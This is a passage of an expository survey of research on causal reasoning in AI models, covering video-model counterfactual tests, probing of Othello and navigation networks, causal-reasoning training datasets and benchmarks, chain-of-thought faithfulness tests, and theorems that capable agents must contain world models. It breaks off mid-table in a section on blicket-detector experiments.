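A model that generates video has to predict how objects will move, so it might learn physical causes from its training videos. Researchers have mostly tested this by changing the scene and comparing the resulting videos. *What-If World* (2026) uses 319 pairs of driving and robot scenes that differ in one physical detail. The best of nine models scored 51.7% on whether the difference had the right consequences, and the models did best on changes that look familiar.

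Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 scenes of chain reactions, such as falling dominoes, in a physics simulator. Nine openly available models each received the first frame and a description, and generated what happened next. The researchers then removed, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and ran both the simulator and the models again. They measured whether motion started or stopped where it should, and whether motion that the change should not affect stayed the same.

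The models did poorly on both. The best scores for preserving unaffected motion were only about 0.25 to 0.30 out of 1. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical when the change should have made them differ, and others differed in the wrong way.

These scores do not isolate causal understanding, because the models also did poorly on the original scenes. On average, the overlap between the moving areas in the generated and simulated videos was 0.19 out of 1, and only 0.04 when the motion also had to happen at the right moment. Describing the whole chain of events to the models raised the stricter score only to 0.07. In a closer check of 90 videos, 84% of the first failures were basic, such as objects changing or an expected event not happening. These failures give little indication of whether a model can predict what should happen next. The other 16% were errors in how one event led to another,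 its timing or the outcome.

Better video prediction would not be enough for counterfactual questions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat pushed by a current that the model cannot see, and proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot by itself say where the boat would have gone under a different action. As in the firing squad example, one first has to use the actual outcome to infer the hidden circumstances. If the action and the current act as separate forces, there is a simple approximation over short times:

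what would have happened ≈ what did happen + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action)

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will move 10 metres at full power and 4 metres at low power. If the boat actually moves only 7 metres at full power, the corrected prediction for low power in the same current is about 1 metre. In tests on images from four simulators, this correction raised R² from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96 without retraining. The researchers supplied the assumption about separate forces, so the model did not have to discover it.

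### One causal model or many local rules

These experiments have two main interpretations. A network may have a unified causal model that it uses for many purposes, or it may have a patchwork of local rules that agree on common cases. The difference is subtle because a causal model is also a collection of mechanisms, one for each variable. In a unified model, the mechanisms share the same variables, and each still holds when something else changes.

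The five incompatible force formulas support the patchwork account, as do some findings about Othello. Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello network to reconstruct the whole board. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real board. The network had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose a move. Vafa and colleagues also cite researchers who examined the inside of an Othello network and found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board.

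The edits to impossible boards and the teleported taxi are evidence for shared variables. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one version of Othello's rules and found that the networks used a common representation of the board across versions, with a small circuit that selected which rules to apply. A network could have both shared variables and the separate rules, since many small rules could together maintain one board that the rest of the network uses. Claude had both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and the route through Texas, so a single answer can involve both a shortcut and a derivation.

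Further interventions could separate the readings more clearly:

- **Change one variable and ask several questions.** If a network uses a single board, altering a disc should change its legal moves, its count of the discs and its judgement of who is winning. With separate rules, some answers would change and others would not.
- **Change a mechanism.** After learning that one street has closed, a network with a unified map should reroute every trip that used it and leave the others alone.
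- **Combine changes.** A patchwork may handle each of two edits on its own and fail when both occur together.
- **Swap the causal role of a variable.** In the treatment example, the right answer depends on whether the third variable is severity or a complication. If a language model uses the graph, moving its internal representation of that role from one problem to the other should reverse its answer.

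Experiments on small networks show that training on prediction alone can produce a world model that the network uses. They also suggest that varied training data matter. Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on tournament games failed at once, much like the taxi network trained on shortest routes. A large language model may therefore have a good causal model of a subject that its training text covers from many angles and a poor model of another. The small-network results do not show which subjects those are.

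In large models too, probes alone cannot show whether a model uses the information they find. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes probes that recover the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Meta's Llama-2, but recovering a city's location does not show that the model uses it to plan a journey. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes could read spatial information in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text, but that interventions on this information did not selectively affect spatial tasks.

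Othello and Manhattan also have a known, finite set of states, so the researchers knew which variables to look for and what each edit should do. Nobody has a complete list of the variables in a hospital or an economy. A probe can test only for variables that a researcher has thought of, so it might miss the model's most useful one.

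## Training models to reason about causes, 2023 to 2026

The networks that learned Othello or the streets of Manhattan acquired their world models as a by-product of predicting the next move. Researchers have also tried to teach models causal reasoning deliberately. Question generators like CLadder's can supply unlimited training material, but a model may learn a generator's patterns instead of causal reasoning. A trained model therefore needs to be tested on problems from another source.

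### Learning a rule from examples

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, trained a very small network, with 67 million parameters, from scratch so that it could not have met the material before. Each of its 175,000 training examples listed the arrows of a causal graph and asked whether one variable causes another. The rule to learn was transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. (The rule can fail, for instance when two effects cancel, but the study assumes that this does not happen.)

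The training graphs were single chains of three to six variables, some with arrows reversed at random. The tests included longer chains, sentences in shuffled order and graphs with branches. The researchers also trained a network on d-separation in the same way, and gave the d-separation examples to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows accuracy on branching graphs, where guessing would score about 50%.

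| Variables in the graph | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: small network | 88% | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| Transitivity: GPT-4, no extra training | 95% | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| d-separation: small network | 70% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| d-separation: trained Llama | 80% | 74% | 72% | 67% |
| d-separation: GPT-4, no extra training | 53% | 54% | 62% | 52% |

The small network could apply transitivity to causal graphs with shapes absent from its training data, though less reliably on larger ones. It could barely apply d-separation to graphs with ten variables. More varied training data helped. In a test with shuffled sentences and reversed arrows, a network trained only on forward chains got 78% of the three-variable cases right, while one also trained on reversed arrows got them all right.

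Transfer to other tests was modest. Training on d-separation raised Llama's accuracy on CLEAR's yes-or-no questions about d-separation from 60% to 70%. On Corr2Cause, training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. However, the published scores imply that only about 16% of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, so a program that called every claim valid would score about 0.27. Training on d-separation, the rule Corr2Cause is built on, raised Llama's score only to 0.20.

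### Rewarding correct answers

Estimating an effect requires arithmetic as well as following the arrows in a causal graph. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) generated causal models with ten variables and asked seven kinds of question about them, such as the probability that a cause was necessary for its effect. They used the method that produced CaLM, a test from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

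The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and had it imitate a few solutions as a warm-up. They then trained copies on 3,500 questions by several methods. One copy imitated correct solutions. Two others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward when the final answer is right. The table gives accuracy on CaLM and three altered versions.

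| | Original | Reworded | Without naming the quantity to calculate | Only questions that need adjustment for a confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 57% | 65% | 38% | 41% |
| Warm-up only | 51% | 47% | 34% | 39% |
| Imitation | 70% | 62% | 40% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning (mean of two methods) | 93% | 86% | 90% | 84% |

The better of the two reinforcement-learning methods scored 93.5% on CaLM, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. But part of that gap probably reflects the conventions of the test. In one example that Chen and colleagues give, the outcome has a probability of 44% when traffic congestion is low and 5% when it is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, high congestion would have made the outcome more likely. The outcome would have been much less likely, but the answer key is "yes" because it was calculated by subtracting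 the two numbers in the wrong order. If other questions of this kind have the same fault, training on them teaches a model to match the faulty key. The five larger models without this training, including o3, scored between 18% and 32% on this kind of question.

The comparison between training methods is more informative, because every copy of the model could learn the same conventions. On questions where a confounder mattered, the model scored 54% after imitation training and 84% after reinforcement learning. The best copy also recognised 87% of the questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information, compared with 52% after the warm-up alone. The prompt told the models how to report missing information.

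All these tests are variations on CaLM, and the training questions also follow a pattern taken from CaLM's generator. The results therefore do not show how well the skill transfers to problems with a different design.

### Broader training, tested elsewhere

*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this transfer for several training sets, including its own, UniCo. UniCo's 66,603 examples cover 18 kinds of question at all three of Pearl's levels and are written in mathematical symbols, as short computer programs or as stories.

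Dai and colleagues also limited shortcuts in the questions their generator produces. At first, a simpler calculation, such as the plain difference between treated and untreated cases, gave the right answer to 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions. They reduced this share to 38%, which added only 1.7 percentage points to accuracy on UniCo's own test.

Training on UniCo raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, from 24% to 51% on that test. The next table gives average scores on seven tests by other researchers, including CLadder, Corr2Cause and CaLM. CauGym is Chen and colleagues' training set, and CDCR consists of adapted CLadder items.

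| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 60% | 57% |
| CDCR | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| CauGym | 60% | 63% | 57% |
| UniCo | 68% | 69% | 62% |

CDCR raised Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder from 71% to 82% but lowered its average across the seven tests, so most of what the model learned was specific to CLadder. CauGym helped a little. However, Dai and colleagues trained by imitation, and reinforcement learning on the same questions might have transferred better to other tests.

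UniCo's gains are the best evidence that the skill can carry over to problems from another source. Qwen3-4B improved from 32% to 48% on Corr2Cause, but by only 2 points on Com², a test of everyday reasoning. The gains again seem to come from variety in the training questions. When the researchers trained on only one form of question, accuracy rose by 20 points on that form and by 8 on the other two.

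*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) addresses the further challenge of larger causal models. GPT-5 built simulators in code by adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running the code gives the correct answer to any intervention question, and searching over the possible hidden values does the same for counterfactual questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted problems with two variables and was trained on its own correct solutions, then repeated the process with four, six and eight. This worked better than training only on the smallest simulators or only on the largest.

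All the training simulators used meaningless four-letter names. Training raised accuracy from 15% to 39% on new simulators of that kind and from 18% to 31% on simulators with medical names, counting an answer as correct only if it got the value of every variable in the model right. It also improved answers about medical systems described in prose, where training on code helped more than training on prose. But Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model, scored 40% on the medical simulators without this training, and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

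### Joining mechanisms together

In all these studies, the question contains the causal model. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* instead puts an invented world into the training data. A program generates a causal graph with true-or-false variables and turns observations from it into text. Language models trained on this text then have to make predictions and answer association and intervention questions about that world.

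The models learned individual mechanisms, and they handled altered conditions if their training had included some examples of those conditions. They had difficulty combining mechanisms into new chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying what they had learned on one task to another. The causal hierarchy theorem might explain some of their errors about interventions, because observations alone often don't determine the answer, but it doesn't explain the failure to build chains, since a model that has learned each link has the information needed to connect them.

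Some models have the same difficulty when the prompt states every link. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, used a puzzle about a party. Xinyu will be happy if she gets at least seven sweets. Ara will be happy if he gets seven or if Xinyu is happy, and so on through eight guests to Yasmin. The quantity of interest is the probability that one guest's happiness is both necessary and sufficient for another's. Where all of Xinyu's influence on Yasmin passes through Celine, this probability is a product:

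P(Xinyu to Yasmin) = P(Xinyu to Celine) × P(Celine to Yasmin)

If the two factors are 0.6 and 0.5, the result must be 0.3, whether one calculates it directly or in two stages. The researchers asked seven models many yes-or-no questions about who would be happy and calculated the probabilities from the replies.

Only o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, answered correctly and consistently by every route. After seeing two solved examples, GPT-4o got most of the products right but never the direct quantity from Xinyu to Yasmin. In its working, it left out causes stated in the puzzle, drew conclusions that did not follow, or stopped partway along the chain. Most models' errors increased with each additional person between cause and effect, while o1 remained accurate. Maasch and colleagues used a single puzzle to demonstrate their method, and o1 differs from the other models in more than the length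 of its working.

### People, models and written working

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, studied the effect of written working by asking more than 20 models for answers with and without it. They compared the models with 48 students from an earlier experiment. In a typical case, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility, which makes mobility a collider. The task was to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one of these three factors was, given information about the others.

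The descriptions contained no probabilities, so no single number was correct. The researchers instead fitted a small causal model to each set of ratings:

P(E=1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time, both strengths are 0.8 and b is 0.1. If the effect has occurred and the second cause is absent, the probability that the first is present is 89%. If the second cause is present, this probability falls to 54%, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. Psychologists call this drop explaining away.

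Most language models showed much more explaining away than the students, whose ratings dropped by only about 10 points. This small drop may be a reasonable answer to a vague question, although Dettki and colleagues treat it as a human bias. If the strengths are 0.5 and b is 0.6, the correct drop is only from 57% to 53%. The fitted models suggest that the students allowed more for unmentioned causes than most language models. The students also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, which is harder to defend because the causes were independent under the instructions and the students weren't told whether the effect had occurred. Most language models avoided this mistake.

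Most models were more consistent when they wrote out their reasoning. A causal model fitted to ten of a language model's eleven judgments then predicted the remaining one better, especially when the prompt contained irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already highly consistent without written reasoning, but it made the judgments of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had varied a good deal, much less variable. However, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a related study of 30 models, found that written reasoning made Claude 3.5 Haiku worse at treating independent causes as independent.

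Letting models write out their reasoning probably helps on CounterBench too. Commercial models limited to one-word replies scored about 50% on it, but Qwen3-4B, which Dai and colleagues tested without that limit, scored 68% before any causal training.

A consistent reasoner can still be wrong in an open-ended domain if it treats the listed causes as the only ones. Many of the models came close to doing this, though the prompts did not specify whether to consider other causes.

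### Whether the working produces the answer

A model's written reasoning usually agrees with its answer, but this association doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer. The question is a confounder because it affects both. The model could get the answer directly from the question and also write reasoning that fits that answer.

Asking a model the same question with and without written reasoning steps is an intervention, and the gains show that writing the steps helps. The extra computation that a longer reply gives the network could explain these gains, so the answer may not depend on the content of the steps.

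Dai and colleagues used a more direct test, RFEval by Han, Lee and Do, which keeps the question the same but alters a model's reasoning partway through and lets the model continue. RFEval counts a case as faithful if the original and altered reasoning each lead coherently to their own answer, and the alteration changes the later reasoning or the answer. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the steps.

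| Qwen3-4B, share of faithful cases | Before training on UniCo | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 31% | 95% |
| Legal decisions | 75% | 87% |
| Questions about tables | 77% | 92% |

Before training, 64% of the medical cases failed because the reply was incoherent after the alteration. The alteration lacked the required effect on the reasoning or answer in only 5%. So the written reasoning often affected what came after it, but a reader could not rely on the answer to follow logically from it.

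A faithful model is not necessarily accurate, since RFEval gives credit to a model that follows a planted mistake to a wrong conclusion and may deny it to one that silently corrects the mistake. The results are also for small models and do not include problems with a stated causal graph. A good test would be to replace severity with a complication in the model's written reasoning on the treatment example. If that reasoning produces the answer, the recommendation should reverse.

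Current evidence does not justify assuming that a model's written reasoning caused a particular answer. For some purposes this does not matter. If the reasoning states every assumption and step, a reader can check whether the conclusion follows, however the network reached it.

### Handing the calculation to a solver

Researchers in these studies mark all the generated problems using answers calculated by programs, so a language model does not have to do the calculation itself. The survey *CausalEval* (2024) distinguishes methods that use the language model as the reasoner from those that use it to assist a formal method. In the second approach, the model translates a situation into a graph or program, and a solver computes the result.

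Consider a short incident report from a clinic: "A storm cut the power on Sunday night and flooded the basement. The backup generator had no fuel, so the fridge warmed up and the vaccines spoiled." The clinic wants to know whether the vaccines would have survived if someone had filled the tank. A language model might write this program:

```
mains     = not storm
generator = fuel
cold      = mains or generator
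spoiled   = not cold
```

The solver follows the three steps for counterfactuals.

1. It takes the facts from the report: there was a storm and no fuel. With these values the program correctly gives spoiled vaccines.
2. It sets `fuel` to true and leaves the storm in place.
3. It recomputes. The mains are still off, but the generator runs, the fridge stays cold and the vaccines survive.

The calculation is correct. But if the generator was in the basement, the second line should be `generator = fuel and not flooded`, and the vaccines would have spoiled anyway. The solver would have computed that answer just as reliably. The report mentions the flood without connecting it to the generator, so the answer depends on whether the model infers a possible connection and finds out where the generator was.

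Experiments also show that when a program does the causal reasoning, the remaining errors arise in translating the text into a graph. Yamin and colleagues used a program to follow the graphs that GPT-4o produced from stories. The program made no errors of its own, so the few wrong answers came from the graphs or from ambiguous stories.

Astorga and colleagues separately measured how well Qwen2.5-7B translates descriptions into programs. They had it translate each of three descriptions 100 times, then compared the causal structure of its programs with that of programs that GPT-5 had written and the researchers had checked.

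| Description | Whole program at once | One variable at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke severity scale, in prose | 20% | 52% |
| Asia network, with probability tables | 69% | 84% |
| Cancer network, with probability tables | 51% | 74% |

These descriptions state every variable and connection, so the model only had to copy the structure accurately. Larger models should do this much better than one with 7 billion parameters. A report like the clinic's is harder in a different way, because it leaves out part of the structure.

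A solver can catch some bad translations, such as a program that does not run or a variable with no value. Astorga and colleagues also turn programs into prose and back, and check that the result behaves like the original. Such checks compare a program with its description, so they cannot find a cause that is missing from both. Their method assumes that someone has supplied the whole causal model, and they leave asking for missing parts to future work.

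## Proofs that a capable agent must have learned a causal model, 2024 to 2026

The evidence so far has come from systems' answers, activations and written working. Another approach is to prove that any agent that makes good enough decisions in enough different conditions must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", often cited as showing that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker, which would count even a regulator that does the same thing in every state as having a model. They then prove a stronger result about causal models.

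### Low regret under every intervention

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and on some variables in its environment. An intervention changes the environment before the agent decides. The intervention may set a variable to a fixed value, or alter it by a rule that depends on that variable alone, such as adding 2 to it. It may also be a mixture, making one change in some fraction of cases and a different change in the rest. The agent knows which intervention took place but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is how much less reward it gets on average than the best possible strategy would.

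Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is at most δ under every such intervention, anyone who knows how the reward works and can see the agent's decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the reward. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its errors grow at most in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

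The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The variables include every common cause of any two of them, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the reward. This covers classification and forecasting but not, for example, choosing a patient's treatment. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could do without this assumption.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
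- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For instance, if a variable changes how widely the rewards vary but not their average, the agent's decisions reveal nothing about it.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep sorting patients by risk without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

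### Reading a causal model from bets

The main idea of the proof can be shown with just two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, that have no common cause. The agent bets on the value of Y, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let p be the unknown chance that Y = 1 once someone sets X to 1. If the agent bets on Y = 0 in that case, the bet shows only that p is at most 1/2.

To find p itself, one also forces Y to be 1 in a fraction q of cases and leaves it to its usual mechanism in the rest. Then

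P(Y=1) = q + (1 − q)p.

As q rises from 0 to 1, an agent with no regret must switch its bet from Y = 0 to Y = 1 at the point where both bets are equally good:

q + (1 − q)p = 1/2, so p = (1/2 − q)/(1 − q).

If the agent switches at q = 2/7, then p = (3/14)/(5/7) = 0.3. (If p is above 1/2, one forces Y to be 0 instead.)

Repeating the procedure with other interventions fills in the rest of the causal model:

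| Intervention on X | The agent switches at | Chance that Y = 1 without forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 1 | q = 2/7 | 0.3 |
| Set to 0 | q = 4/9 | 0.1 |
| None | q = 3/8 | 0.2 |

The first two rows show that X affects Y. The third shows that X equals 1 in half of cases, because 0.2 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.3. The agent never bet on X and may never have observed it. The general proof works backwards from the reward in a similar way, one variable at a time.

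An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.05 per bet compared with the best choice, it may pick either bet while the chance that Y = 1 is between 0.475 and 0.525. A switch at q = 2/7 then shows only that p is between 0.265 and 0.335. This is precise enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.1, so the arrow from X to Y can still be detected. But an arrow that changed the chance that Y = 1 by only 2 percentage points would go undetected. Richens and Everitt ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and confirmed that an agent's decisions can reveal the causal model.

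The theorem also limits what training on observations alone can achieve. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations almost never determine a causal model, so without further assumptions they can't produce an agent with low regret under every intervention. Suppose an agent has only watched two coins, X and Y, match 90% of the time. If someone then sets X to 1, the agent can't tell whether to accept a bet on Y = 1 that has to win 70% of the time to pay off. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to perform well in changed conditions implicitly requires causal discovery.

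### Agents with goals that take several steps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a second theorem in *General agents contain world models*. In this theorem, the environment's rules stay the same and the agent has to achieve many different goals.

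The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and does not randomise its choices. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

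The recovery procedure again looks for the point at which the agent switches. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this number from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then push the closed door on 20 occasions and have it open at most k times;
- press the right button, then push the closed door on 20 occasions and have it open more than k times.

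The door has a 42% chance of opening at most 5 times and a 61% chance of opening at most 6 times, so a perfect robot presses the right button for every k up to 5 and the left button from k = 6 onwards. Dividing 6 by 20 gives 0.3. The observer only needs to see which button the robot presses first and doesn't have to watch it push the door. Repeating this for each state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities.

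Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate P̂ is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with 20 attempts has depth 41, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first button press takes one. For the door example, if the robot is perfect, the error is at most 0.10 with 20 attempts and 0.01 with 2,000. With 2,000 attempts, the error is at most about 0.03 even if the robot succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one. But for rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. If an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the error with 20 attempts can be as high as 0.007, which is seven times the chance itself.

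The result is different for short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not know any of the transition probabilities, only which action is most likely to reach the goal. For example, it will push a door rather than pull it whether the chances of opening it are 90% and 20% or 31% and 30%. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choice is consistent with every possible probability.

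The bets in the first theorem also involved a single decision, but the forced outcomes provided a known probability to compare with the unknown one. In the second theorem, repeated attempts provide the comparison. Without forced outcomes or repeated attempts, an agent's choices reveal only a ranking.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals involving up to 50 attempts, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure can therefore work even where the theorem gives no useful guarantee, since the agents failed completely on some goals. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that a model can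 be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

### What transition probabilities leave open

A model of state transitions predicts what each of the agent's actions will do, but it can leave the causal links between variables undetermined. Suppose a machine's state consists of whether a pump is running and whether a pipe is under pressure. After the agent presses "start", the pump is running and the pipe is under pressure in 45% of cases, neither is true in 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%. An agent that knows these probabilities can plan optimally with its "start" button, even though they don't determine whether the pump affects the pressure or the pressure affects the pump.

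The transition probabilities could be the same whether the pump raises the pressure or a pressure switch starts the pump, because the pump and the pressure change within the same time step. But if someone jams the pump so that it can't run, the pipe will be under pressure 10% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Shorter time steps could help by showing which changes first. If jamming the pump were one of the agent's own actions, the transition model would already include the result.

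Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. Their 2024 theorem, which covers changed environments, guarantees a causal model of everything that affects the reward, while their 2025 theorem, which covers new goals, guarantees knowledge of what the agent's own actions do.

### Weaker assumptions, 2026

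Real agents often act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings and fail badly at some goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves "selection theorems" that cover such agents. The theorems show what an agent must represent if its regret is low on average over a specified set of tests.

Nayebi treats each test as a bet between two outcomes and measures regret as a share of the best possible success rate. If the better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

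regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Suppose an agent's average regret is 3%. It can choose wrongly at most 4% of the time on bets that the better choice wins 80% of the time (m = 0.3), but up to about three-quarters of the time on bets that the better choice wins 51% of the time. An agent's choices are therefore informative only if enough of the tests have a clear right answer.

When the agent sees the full state, low average regret on the kind of goals that Richens and colleagues used is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, these probabilities answer questions at Pearl's second level. Nayebi also proves that the probabilities, like experimental results, do not in general settle counterfactual questions unless the environment is deterministic.

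When the agent sees only part of the state, even-odds bets show which outcome it should expect but not how likely that outcome is. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning run from 5% to 95% in equal steps, a perfect agent that gives an event a 72% chance prefers the event to the seven worst lotteries, which gives an estimate of 70%. Low regret also requires memory. If two corridors look the same but the exit is probably on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that forgets which corridor it entered must do badly in at least one.

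Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise, if their failure rate is below 1/2. The proof requires this limit because an agent that chooses between two options by coin toss always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

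Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on the door staying shut for three pushes in a row than on it opening at the next push, but would rather bet on it opening at the next push than on it staying shut for four in a row. Then p, the probability that a push opens the door, is less than (1 − p)³ and more than (1 − p)⁴, so it is between 0.276 and 0.318.

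Cifuentes's theorem also covers agents that can't see the full state. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so after choosing the first button the agent can act at random until the right events occur. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden dynamics.

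A single goal requires far less knowledge than these large sets of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that maximises one reward in an environment with n states and m actions. The agent has no memory and does not randomise, so its strategy is a list of one action for each state. There are mⁿ possible lists. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, each list is best in an equal share of possible environments, so learning which list is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

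For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so a perfect strategy for one reward reveals almost nothing about them. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores the information, and they have not extended the result to strategies that are good but not perfect.

### What the proofs imply for real systems

All these theorems have the form "if an agent performs this well, it must have learned this much". They apply to a hospital's prediction program or a language model only if that system performs well enough. The 2024 theorem sets a demanding condition, which is low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with low regret under fewer interventions would still have some causal knowledge, but they have not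 proved how much.

Success on familiar tasks does not show that the condition holds. In the betting example, an agent that knows nothing about X could always bet on Y = 0 and make no mistakes when X is set to 1, when X is set to 0 or when nobody intervenes, because Y = 1 is less likely in each case.

A broader test can miss the problem too. Suppose an agent knows that Y = 1 in 20% of cases but ignores X, so it always switches its bet at q = 3/8. With q chosen at random, it makes the right bet 91% of the time when X is set to 1 and 93% of the time when X is set to 0. Its average loss is only about 0.005 per bet, but the loss reaches 0.125 between q = 2/7 and q = 4/9, where the agent is often wrong. These are the only bets that depend on whether X affects Y, so a test of causal knowledge has to include enough of them.

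Failure in a changed environment is direct evidence that a system does not meet the condition. The taxi network trained on shortest routes did almost perfectly on ordinary trips but mostly failed when it had to take detours, so neither theorem gives a reason to credit it with a good model of the city. Richens and colleagues acknowledge, though, that an agent may know its environment well and plan badly, so failure does not prove that a system lacks a model. GPT-4o's answers about stories showed a similar gap between having the right causal graph and using it. If failures become more common as the number of steps grows, poor planning is the more likely explanation.

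The theorems also assume that somebody has already identified all the relevant variables. Anyone recovering the model from the agent's bets has to know that X and Y exist and be able to describe interventions on them. The pneumonia records, for example, left out intensive care, so an agent could have low regret under every intervention on the recorded columns and still give dangerous advice about which patients to send home.

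The theorems also do not show how an agent stores what it knows. The three switching points in the betting example, 2/7, 4/9 and 3/8, contain the same information as the causal model. An agent could store those three numbers and look up the right one, and only the observer would need to do the algebra that turns them into a causal model. Pearl and Mackenzie argued for a compact representation because such a list would soon become impractical in a large environment, but that argument is about memory and is not part of the proofs. Richens and colleagues also state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Finding that out requires interventions on the network's activations, like those that teleported the taxi.

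The recovery procedures may be more useful as tests than the theorems are as guarantees. A researcher could describe the same hospital to a language model many times, vary the intervention and the odds, and work out which probabilities its choices imply. If its choices imply that treating everyone would cure 70% of patients in one version and 50% in another that differs only in wording, its regret must be substantial in at least one of them. The researcher could run this check without seeing the model's weights or written reasoning, and without knowing the true recovery rate.

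## Agents that choose their own experiments, 2022 to 2026

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the evidence and a language model only had to draw a conclusion. In an open-ended domain, an agent also has to decide what to try. Agents trained from scratch on small causal worlds learned to do this, but a language-model agent has to do it in an unfamiliar system without further training.

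Psychologists study this skill in children with the blicket detector, a box that lights up when objects called blickets are on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. "Blicket" is a made-up word, so children have to find out which objects are blickets from what the box does.

### One cause or two together

Suppose someone puts objects A and B on the box together and the box lights up. Four explanations fit, and each implies a different result when the objects are tested alone.

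| Explanation | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | on | on | off |
| Only B matters | on | off | on |
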